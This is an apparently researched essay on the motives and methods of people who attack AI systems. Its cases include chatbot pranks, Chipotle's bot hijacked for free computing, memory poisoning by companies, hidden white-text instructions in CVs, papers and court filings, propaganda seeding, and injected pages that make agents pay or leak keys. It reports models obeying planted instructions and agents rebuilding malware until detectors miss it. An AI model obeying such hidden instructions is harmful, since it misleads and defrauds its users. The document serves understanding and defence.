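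Microsoft deleted offensive tweets and took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, too fast for staff to check each message. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) opened with an apology. The company attributed the episode to a coordinated attack by a subset of users, and admitted a "critical oversight" in its preparations. The blogger thought this description understated Microsoft's fault, because a leftover command is an ordinary software defect that routine testing should catch. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and sent the same message several times a second until Microsoft removed it again.

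The trolls gained amusement and an audience, and there is no sign that any of them made money. But fun may not have been the motive for all of them, since some may have been committed racists who wanted to spread a slogan. People who had never spoken to Tay also saw the abuse.

### Company chatbots that insulted or undersold their owners

Later attacks on customer-service chatbots were usually less vicious, and some began with a real complaint. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot could not find the parcel, pass him to a person or give him a phone number. He was so frustrated that he "tried to find out what it actually could do", he told Sky News, as quoted by Barrhead News. The chatbot wrote a poem about how useless DPD was, called DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world", and swore when he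 asked it to.

Beauchamp's screenshots had 1.3 million views on X by the time TIME reported the story, and they made a fair point about the product. DPD quickly gave way under the pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that the company told the Guardian an error had followed a system update and that it had disabled the AI part of the service. The update may explain why the chatbot was so easy to manipulate, but it doesn't explain the customer's motive. A University of Sydney (2026) commentary blames the company for launching the chatbot without adequate oversight.

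Absurd requests are a popular variation. A user named Bakke got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to add "no takesies backsies". The story spread widely, but the dealer was never likely to hand over the car. In 2025, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water from a Taco Bell ordering system. Pranks like this give the customer a funny story and waste a few minutes of the restaurant's time. Tedium (2025) points out that these systems pass strange orders to a human employee, so what looks like a crash may be a safeguard.

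A British case from February 2026 looks similar, but the customer probably wanted cheap goods rather than amusement. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how the customer spent an hour persuading a small firm's chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80%. The customer placed an order worth over £8,000 and paid a deposit, but the owner cancelled the order and returned the money. The only source is the owner's anonymous Reddit post, so the account may be inaccurate.

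Such offers can be expensive for a company if a court enforces them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. That passenger was not an attacker, since he had asked an honest question and relied on the answer. Someone who has argued with a chatbot for an hour would find it much harder to claim they reasonably believed its offer.

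### The burrito bot that wrote code

In March 2026, users discovered that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, would also answer programming questions. Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, wrote one widely noticed post about it. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) lists Docket among the tools for testing AI agents, so Chipotle's embarrassment was also good publicity for Hooda's business. The article describes the damage to Chipotle as minor and reports that the company had already stopped the off-topic conversations.

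Some developers took the joke further. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with Chipotle's servers, and advertised the result as "free inference via fast food". Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to a popular coding program and called the product ChipotlAI Max. He told Gizmodo that it began as a joke but appealed to programmers who could not afford commercial coding tools. He had also hoped that Chipotle would offer him a marketing deal, but the company closed off the access.

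The objective was misuse enablement, but at least four motives went into it: amusement, attention, free computing and a complaint about prices.

### Pranks, protest, journalism and security research

Attackers' motives are often clearer from what they do after they succeed than from the attack itself. A prankster shows the result to friends or followers. A protester adds a complaint and wants the company to change something. A journalist uses the result to inform readers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) mentions one such case, in which a BBC reporter tricked ChatGPT into calling him a champion hot-dog eater. A good-faith security researcher tries to get the flaw repaired, takes only the data needed to prove it exists, and tells the owner before making it public. Beauchamp, who began as a customer, was partly a prankster and partly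 a protester.

Security researchers also look for flaws that are less eye-catching than a chatbot's insults but far more useful to criminals. CX Today's *3 Times Customer Chatbots Went Rogue* reports that in August 2025, researchers at the news outlet Cybernews used a single prompt of about 400 characters to make Lenovo's chatbot expose live session cookies. These small pieces of data keep a person logged in to a website, and a thief who has one may be able to enter the account without a password.

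People who test an AI system out of curiosity sometimes move on to other targets. AI Magazine (2025) describes two researchers, Ian and Sam, who tried prompt injection on the chatbot that handles job applications for McDonald's. When it failed, they noticed a staff login page and tried common passwords. Within 30 minutes they had full access to the application data. The chatbot had attracted them, but they got in through an ordinary intrusion rather than an attack on an AI.

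### From curiosity to paid work

A company can encourage curious people to report a flaw to it privately. A disclosure policy sets out where to send a report, what to leave alone, such as other customers' records, and how long to keep the flaw secret while the company fixes it. In return, the company usually promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. A bug bounty adds a payment, normally to the first person who reports a flaw, with more money for more serious flaws. This gives someone who might have posted a screenshot a reason to write a careful report and wait.

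Bounties work well for a flaw like Lenovo's, which engineers can reproduce, fix and retest. They work less well for jailbreaks, because the supply of new tricks is endless, as Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* points out. Instead of paying for every new wording, a company gets more for its money by rewarding only results that are hard to achieve, such as one method that works on many forbidden subjects.

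Some people attack AI systems as a job. Inie and colleagues report that model developers urgently needed people to attack their products, and used the collections of jailbreaks that hobbyists had published. Some of the 28 participants in the study already had such jobs, and one participant said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Even the professionals took ideas from Twitter when they built their tools. People who are paid for this work have a financial motive, but they may still be curious.

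Payments and rules will not deter everyone. A person who wants to damage public confidence in a company has little reason to join a bounty programme that requires silence. A bounty would not have stopped Beauchamp either, though he might have been satisfied with a phone number.

### Are these attacks harmless?

A rude answer in a private chat does little damage. One participant in the interview study asked who would care if the attacker was the only person to see it. Inie and colleagues distinguish the "actor", who writes the prompt, from the "subject", who is exposed to the result. Beauchamp was both the actor and the only subject of the DPD chatbot's replies until he published them. The trolls who attacked Tay exposed many other people to what they had made it write.

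Publishing an attack also lets others repeat it, sometimes with worse intentions. One participant explained prompt injection to an acquaintance who had shown him a website that generated illustrated children's stories. The acquaintance then attacked the site, which began to display pictures of people being beheaded. Dezendorf posted a step-by-step guide to doing what he had done with Pepper with other companies' chatbots, including those of Home Depot and Expedia. Programmers made dozens of copies of his code. The lawyer Joseph DeMarco compared the use of Pepper to taking too many free cheese samples, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the guide created a real legal risk because it invited others to join in.

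Good intentions do not limit the damage either. Robert Tappan Morris wrote a self-spreading program "simply to see if it could be done". He released it in 1988, and it brought down the early internet. A penetration tester writing for TechTarget at first dismissed the $1 Chevrolet as a joke with no serious consequences for business. The tester's opinion later "changed dramatically", and the article goes on to discuss prompt injection. Someone who can trick a chatbot into making a silly promise can use the same skill to make an agent send money, if the agent has permission to make payments.

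Publicity also often leads to repairs. DPD and Chipotle both acted quickly once people were laughing at them, and open sharing helped model developers fix the flaws that the interviewees had found. But VentureBeat notes that while the makers of large public models usually block a shared trick quickly, other companies that run chatbots find it much harder to keep up. A post that makes ChatGPT safer may therefore leave a small business more exposed. Repairs can also make a model duller. One participant complained that safety updates had given ChatGPT an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

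It is hard to tell how often criminals reuse hobbyists' tricks, because a copied prompt does not show where it came from. Only one participant in the interview study remembered any criticism for publishing jailbreaks, and that was a single complaint. This may be because publishing them did little harm in the first months, or because the people harmed did not know whom to blame.

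## Who tries to skew what AI systems say, and what do they gain?

Pranksters want a chatbot to fail publicly. Sellers, job applicants and propagandists who manipulate an AI system want it to keep working and its users to keep trusting it, because they gain only if somebody acts on its answers. They also have good reason to hide their successes, so the cases we know about probably come from the more careless attackers.

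### The search-engine precedent

Early search engines ranked a page largely by its words, so site owners repeated popular search terms in white text on a white background, which the engine would count but visitors could not see. This was a form of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting pages to rank higher, whether honestly or deceptively. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, connects this trick to the hidden instructions that people now write for AI.

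Google's founders made the words on a page matter less by counting links as well, on the theory that people link to pages they find useful. Their PageRank formula gives page *p* the score

*R*(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ *R*(*q*)/*L*(*q*),

where the sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is usually 0.85. Spammers answered with link farms, large groups of pages that exist only to link to a client's site. A page that nobody links to still has a score of 0.15/*N*. If its only link goes to the client, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15/*N*, or about 0.13/*N*. A thousand such pages give the client about 128/*N*, while the average page on the web has 1/*N*.

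Search companies learned to discount links from suspected link farms and to demote the sites that used them. Spammers then looked for other ways to raise their sites' rankings, and the contest continues.

### One answer in place of a list

Someone who gets ten links from a search engine can see who runs each site, skip the ones that look like advertising, and compare the rest. A chatbot makes that comparison for them and may name a single product. It often links to its sources, but the reader has to follow the links to find out whether the praise came from the seller's own blog.

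Ranking first is now worth more, because a shop that came fourth in a list of links still got some visitors, while a shop that a language model ranks fourth may not appear in the answer at all. Attackers can also do more with hidden text, which could only give a search engine false evidence about a page but which a language model may follow as an instruction.

### Companies that plant their own recommendations

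Many websites now have a button marked "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's chatbot with a prompt already filled in. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that 31 companies had added instructions to this prompt for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. The companies were using this technique, known as memory poisoning, to advertise themselves.

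The method avoids one of the usual defences against prompt injection. Developers train models to resist instructions found in web pages, but this instruction arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant is likely to treat it as the user's own. A careful visitor could still read the full prompt in the link before clicking.

All the companies were real businesses. Some were in health and finance, and one sold security products. Most of them probably saw this as marketing. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" that makes future citations more likely. It is unclear whether the buttons do this. The Microsoft team counted attempts and did not measure whether recommendations changed or sales rose. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, the team could no longer reproduce behaviour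 that others had reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

Other companies put the instruction in the page itself. In its April 2026 web scan, Google found sites that tried to make AI assistants promote one business over its rivals. Most of these attempts were simple, but the team thought an automated SEO suite had generated one of the more complex ones. If so, some site owners may be paying for injections without knowing it.

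The gain could be larger when an AI agent does the shopping. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports on StakeBench, a benchmark that tested two web agents in 3,168 adversarial trials. Instructions planted in content the agents read succeeded between 42% and 68% of the time. In one test, the researchers changed only a product's picture, and the agent's selection rate for that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. Those percentages match 3 and 23 out of 30, so the test may have been small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In some trials the shopper still got an acceptable product while a competing seller lost out. The shopper would then have no reason to complain, and the seller would have no way of finding out.

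### Planting a false claim to see what happens

A company may not need an instruction if it can publish an article that ranks itself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes testing this with an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their results in a recent hot-dog-eating contest in South Dakota and put him first. It included other real reporters, who had agreed to take part, and some invented ones. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking.

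Germain chose a subject that no other page covered, so a system searching the web had only his article to use. A false claim about the best mortgage would have to compete with thousands of pages, many of them written by professionals who also want to rank first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about obscure questions than popular ones. But plenty of commercial questions are obscure, such as which firm in a small town repairs a certain kind of boiler.

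The effect also wore off, at least in this case. When Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* repeated the question later, ChatGPT offered a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real data, it mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it as fake. OpenAI may have improved its product, or articles about the hoax may have filled the gap. The only way to tell which is to test a new claim that nobody has written about.

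### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants used to paste keywords from the advertisement into the margins of their CVs in white text so that simple screening software would find a match. When a language model does the screening, they can instead hide an instruction asking for a favourable assessment. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, dates this practice to soon after March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information.

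An applicant who hides white text in a CV may gain an interview. Suppose software scores 500 applications and a recruiter reads the top 20. A slightly higher score could move the applicant in 21st place into that group, and adding the text is free. A poorly qualified applicant gains less, because a person reads the CV next. The text can also backfire, since a recruiter who copies the document into another program may see it.

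There is little evidence that such instructions help applicants get jobs. Khodayari and colleagues, who found them on the web, could not tell whether any of the candidates were hired. Even the law firm Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a warning to employers, opens with an example from a court rather than a hiring department. Employers rarely publish their screening results, and successful applicants have no reason to admit what they did.

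### Instructions to the reviewers of scientific papers

Scientific publishing offers better evidence because many manuscripts are public. Other researchers review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and some of them now have a chatbot do the review. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to these chatbots in papers on arXiv, usually in white or microscopic type. Lin searched for the same phrases and found 18 such papers.

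Lin found 18 papers on one preprint server that contained instructions to AI reviewers, and none on four others. Ten of the instructions asked only for a positive review, three only for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three outlined the whole review, with four impressive strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because an author could include the instruction in the version sent for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

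One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects that defence because every instruction he found helped the author, while a real trap would contain an instruction of no use to the author, such as a request to review a different paper. He also noticed that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that people copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

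### Did the instructions work?

The wording in the real papers may have had very little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which a model ignored the request to leave out negatives and wrote a positive review with or without the hidden text. In Lin's test, the instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a much larger experiment with 898 conference papers and 12 models. They hid an instruction at the top of each paper by altering a font, so that people saw a harmless copyright notice while software extracted the instruction. Of the papers that Gemini-3-Flash scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, 71% reached 8 with it, compared with fewer than 2% for GPT-5.4.

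These percentages leave out papers that already had a high score. The table shows results for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Papers below 8 without the instruction | Share of those raised to 8 or more | Share of all papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.3% | 65.3% | 9.3% |
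| Gemini-3-Flash | 13.3% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The Gemini models were easy to manipulate, but they already gave most papers an 8 or better, so most authors had nothing to gain. GPT-5.4 scored papers strictly and was hard to manipulate. The result in *Publish to Perish* is consistent with this, because an instruction to flatter can add little when the model already gives high scores. In a further test on Gemini-3-Flash with papers from 2023, an instruction at the end of the paper promoted 87% of the low-scoring ones. The wording of the instruction mattered even more than its placement, but repeating it did not reliably help.

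Even an instruction that always works affects only the reviews that a chatbot writes. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used labels from a detector that classed 21% of all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Each paper had about four reviews. If an author gains three points in one review out of four, the average rises by 0.75. That might get a borderline paper accepted but not a bad one, and the people who make the final decision can see that one review disagrees with the others.

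### How the conferences responded

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the hidden instructions about a week before the 2025 meeting. In a statement now part of ICML's *Publication Ethics*, they called any hidden prompt meant to win a favourable review scientific misconduct. They had forbidden reviewers to use language models to write reviews, but did not accept that ban as an excuse for the prompts. They compared the prompts to bribery, arguing that an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. They found a handful of accepted papers with such prompts and reported the authors to the conference's board, but let the papers stand because people had probably booked their travel.

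The organisers became stricter the following year. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a single injection can lead to the rejection of every submission by the same author, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it. An unnamed author told the American Philosophical Association's blog, in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), about losing a submission at a major conference over a hidden prompt. The author had added the prompt without consulting the co-authors, and the conference had no explicit rule against it at the time.

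ICML also adopted the technique. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. The method detected 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Many of these reviewers had submitted papers themselves, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers.

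In tests before the deadline, most models followed this instruction more than 80% of the time. But GPT-5.4 hardly ever raised a score when Li and colleagues asked for a positive review. Although the two experiments differ in many ways, they suggest that developers have taught some models to resist instructions that look like cheating, but not hidden instructions in general. An author who asked for something that looked innocent might therefore have more success.

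NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews in 2026 and met more resistance. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, but he withdrew the objection when he found hidden prompts in a second paper. Auer argued that treating reviewers as suspects undermines the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews copied from AI.

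### Hidden text in court

In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who had hidden instructions to AI in his court filings. The man was representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical company. After a court clerk refused his request for a default, a ruling in his favour without a trial, he filed a new motion on 24 July. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) recounts how Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space in the motion. They contained tiny white text that told any AI reading the document to agree with the plaintiff and help reverse the clerk's decision.

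The instruction could not have swayed the judge, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to process filings. It might still have reached the other side's lawyers, who could have pasted the motion into a chatbot for a summary. For 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, journalists gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff, and when asked about hidden text, it replied that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. That was only one trial of one model, and lawyers who ran their own tests found that some models flagged such text and others did not, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

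The plaintiff claimed that he was auditing the court's use of AI, but an audit needs a result that the auditor can recognise. ICML's phrases provided one, since their appearance in a review would be hard to explain except by AI use. If the court had granted this motion, the plaintiff could not have told whether an AI had obeyed him or a judge had agreed with him. He also weakened his claim by hiding jokes and a link to a cartoon video in later filings, after the court had warned him. Spader let the lawsuit continue but ordered him to submit all future filings on paper.

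Professionals have tried it too. Earlier in 2026, a labour court in Brazil fined two lawyers about $16,000 for including white text that instructed the court's AI not to challenge their petition. That court did use AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the system itself flagged the text. Neither case benefited the people who tried it, but courts can only punish attempts that someone notices.

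### Political articles written for chatbots

Political actors can publish slanted articles online in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. The best-known suspect is a network of about 150 websites called Pravda, which republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Its sites attract few human readers, so some researchers think its operators are publishing for the software that collects text for AI, though nobody outside the network knows this for certain.

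Measurements of the Pravda network's success differ widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to a Pravda site.

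Different questions probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, in a leading way, and as if it wanted to spread the claim, and the last two approaches encourage bad answers. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly used Pravda sites when reliable sources had published little on the subject. Germain's hot-dog article benefited from a similar lack of reliable sources. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, a propagandist can influence answers about an obscure local rumour much more easily than answers about who started a war.

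The fact that a model repeats a falsehood also doesn't prove that seeding was the cause. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction. Most rumours are spread by ordinary people who aren't trying to influence chatbots. To measure the effect of seeding, a researcher would have to compare how often models repeat a falsehood with and without the seeded articles, and an audit of public chatbots covers only one of these conditions. Controlled poisoning experiments like the one by Graf and colleagues allow this comparison, but so far only on small models.

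The political gain is harder to measure than a sale or an accepted paper, because someone who reads a slogan in a chatbot's answer may already agree with it or may not trust the answer.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Companies have always tried to present themselves well, and few users would object to a product page with clear headings and accurate prices, even if it was written mainly for AI. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* (2026) objects to instructions that order a model to recommend one business or leave out its competitors. The article says these instructions are not optimization and compares them with hidden text and comment spam.

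Spader emphasized the concealment, and on this view the attempt is wrong even if it fails. A filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and hidden text lets one side address a reader without the other side knowing. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* notes that he compared it to an improper private communication with the court.

But concealment can't be the only test. ICML hid its phrases from reviewers, and many researchers approved because the reviewers had promised not to use AI and the phrases did not favour any paper. Google's web scan also found instructions for AI summaries to include useful context, which most readers would welcome. Conversely, Germain's article was a problem because it was false, even though anyone could read it.

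The better test is whether the system's user would object, since it covers both hidden orders and open lies. A shopper who asks an assistant for the best invoicing software wants its judgement of the software and would object if the answer came from a note that a vendor slipped into its memory. The test also separates a CV with clear headings from one with a secret demand for a high score, even if every qualification on both is true. It has to allow for users who have no right to object, such as a reviewer who breaks a promise.

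Paper laundering is harder to judge. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 papers, each with an AI-written review, and asked it to rewrite them. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. Researchers who launder a paper hide nothing and can admit to using AI to improve their writing, so they break no conference's rules. An editor would still object if the science had not improved.

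The rewriting may have improved the paper, though. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) criticises this kind of unrestricted rewriting because it does not separate a paper's scientific content from its presentation, and clearer writing can be a real improvement for human readers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a general shift from explicit instructions to ordinary-looking changes like these. They are harder to stop than hidden white text, which conferences can search for, because conferences can hardly forbid authors to revise their prose.

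## Who attacks AI systems for crime, espionage or sabotage?

Criminals and spies use many of the same tricks as marketers and job applicants, but for larger gains, such as a payment from someone else's AI agent or a copy of a rival's model. Most public information about them comes from companies with something to gain. Security vendors sell protection against these attacks, so they can win customers by raising alarm. AI developers can see what people type into their models, but they choose which cases to publish, and some of the accused are their competitors. Both groups' claims may still be true, but it is worth checking whether a company has found a victim or only an attempt.

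### Getting past an automated gatekeeper

Spammers disguised words to get past filters more than twenty years ago, and fraudsters still have to get past whatever checks their emails, programs or advertisements. If a language model does the checking, they can also try giving it instructions.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some hid their text from human visitors, while others encoded it, split it into pieces or repeated it in several languages. The page's author had labelled the attempts by technique.

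It makes sense for an attacker who cannot see the filter to put several attempts on the same page, because only one has to work. But a reviewer that notices any of them is likely to reject the whole page.

Unit 42 presented this as the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but also wrote that it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. The page is good evidence of what its author wanted, but it doesn't show that any advertising company used an AI reviewer that read or obeyed the hidden text.

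Malware authors can test their programs against security products before using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people it had banned, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program, then repeated the check until nothing flagged it. If the product relies on machine learning, as many do, this is an evasion attack guided by the detector's results.

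Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and took email from at least eight. Anthropic published the names of the malware, so other defenders can look for it, but outsiders cannot check the company's account of how the agents worked.

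Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often verify new customers with software that compares a live picture of a face with an identity document. A fraudster can attack this software with a generated or altered face. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation, which it calls GTG-50020, that used real faces instead. It sent victims to a copy of a verification site that relayed everything to the real one. The victims passed the check with their own faces, so better detection of fake faces would not have stopped the criminals from keeping the verified session.

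### Making an agent pay

An agent that can spend money is a more direct target. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a fake documentation page for a Python software library. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that a programmer's agent looking for help would find it. Hidden text told the agent to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error, and the page supplied a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. The visible part of the page made the same offer to human programmers.

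Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the page with each of 26 language models. The agent paid when using four of them: two of Meta's Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", although it ran the test in its own sandbox with no real money.

The wallet is better evidence about victims, because anyone can look up payments on the Ethereum blockchain. SC Media reports that the wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ether that the page requested. Zscaler thinks the owner may have used the address in earlier attacks. The scam may still have had victims who paid by card, since those payments would not appear on the blockchain. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, since a few dollars would probably not trigger a fraud alert or exceed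 an agent's spending limit.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, omits some of this uncertainty. It states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's own report does not document any.

Its second case was an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake site was the authoritative one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake when they lacked the real site for comparison, but all 26 models rejected it when they had the real site.

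Unit 42 found other sites that tried to make agents buy running shoes, take out a subscription, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. The PayPal page also appears in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April 2026 report for the security company Forcepoint. The running-shoe site is also in Zscaler's list of ten sites linked to a single GitHub account. Adding up the vendors' cases would therefore count some attackers twice.

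It is also unclear whether all these authors wanted money. The hidden text on the running-shoe page presented the purchase as part of a test, which could be a thief's lie or a researcher's honest description.

Several of Sewani's ten pages look more like jokes than attacks. One has instructions for the AI to write a poem about corn, another has instructions to add the word "cows" to summaries, and a third is labelled "AI funnies" in its code. A page with instructions to hand over an API key also has instructions not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition. Sewani classifies that page as key theft and the corn poem as part of a denial-of-service attack. Sewani's report describes every case as ending in a real-world action but shows no victims.

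### Stealing keys, and tools for sale

The strongest evidence that criminals have profited from prompt injection comes from Anthropic. Before it turned to AI companies, GTG-50020, the operation that relayed identity checks, broke into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

One of these companies ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. The attackers injected instructions into the sandbox that made it output the credentials it held, including keys for several AI providers. They then used the victim's keys for their own work and tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

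Thieves can resell a stolen AI key or use it to run their attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. Anthropic reports that other criminals used prompt injection to take keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to different models. Anthropic doesn't name the company with the sandbox, so outsiders can't confirm the story. Still, the attackers used Claude in their operations, so Anthropic could observe them much more closely than a vendor can by scanning web pages.

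Criminals have also begun to sell ready-made injection tools to one another. *Notes from Underground*, published in the summer of 2026 by another security company, Proofpoint, describes tools advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, for example to send the victim's spreadsheets to the attacker. In Proofpoint's example, a calendar invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, so an assistant summarising the day's meetings might read it without any action by the victim.

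Some of these products may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would always process the text that one tool hides in a PDF. The fee also makes small scams unattractive, because a subscriber who earned $3 per victim would need 50 victims a month to cover it, though stolen company data could be worth far more.

Proofpoint, which also sells protection, has not seen criminals use hidden-text emails regularly or on a large scale. It thinks most have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This assessment is more credible than a warning would be, because a security vendor benefits commercially from emphasizing the threat.

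### Getting help that a model should refuse

Many criminals want to use AI systems in their work. This counts as an attack on the AI only if they have to get around a restriction, and developers don't always separate such cases from ordinary use in their threat reports.

The motives are mostly familiar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. One network that OpenAI exposed earlier often targeted American men in their forties with medical jobs, and approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers Chinese-language accounts that asked for help with phishing and malware. It also describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

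In a 2026 case study of covert propaganda, OpenAI traced a post from a ChatGPT account to a group of X accounts that reposted it. The post was about US intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks. The trail is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show whether the post persuaded anyone, and most of the accounts had few or no followers.

Anthropic's September cases involve more serious intrusions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, used Claude to search for passwords and extract customer records. One of them broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. A French-speaking activist spent a month using stolen AI keys to attack European political organisations, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

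Another case is harder to classify. Anthropic attributes a "sustained espionage operation" to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. They scanned foreign government networks and collected military documents, which fits a state's interests. But two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a security company. They also carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China. The group may have worked for the state, hoped to impress an employer, or both.

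Many of these people got around limits on who may use a model, which can be easier than getting around limits on what it will say. A stolen API key makes an attacker look like a paying customer. Proxy services send requests through other people's accounts, which hides that the users are in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Other attackers give a model only part of the job, so that nothing in the conversation looks criminal.

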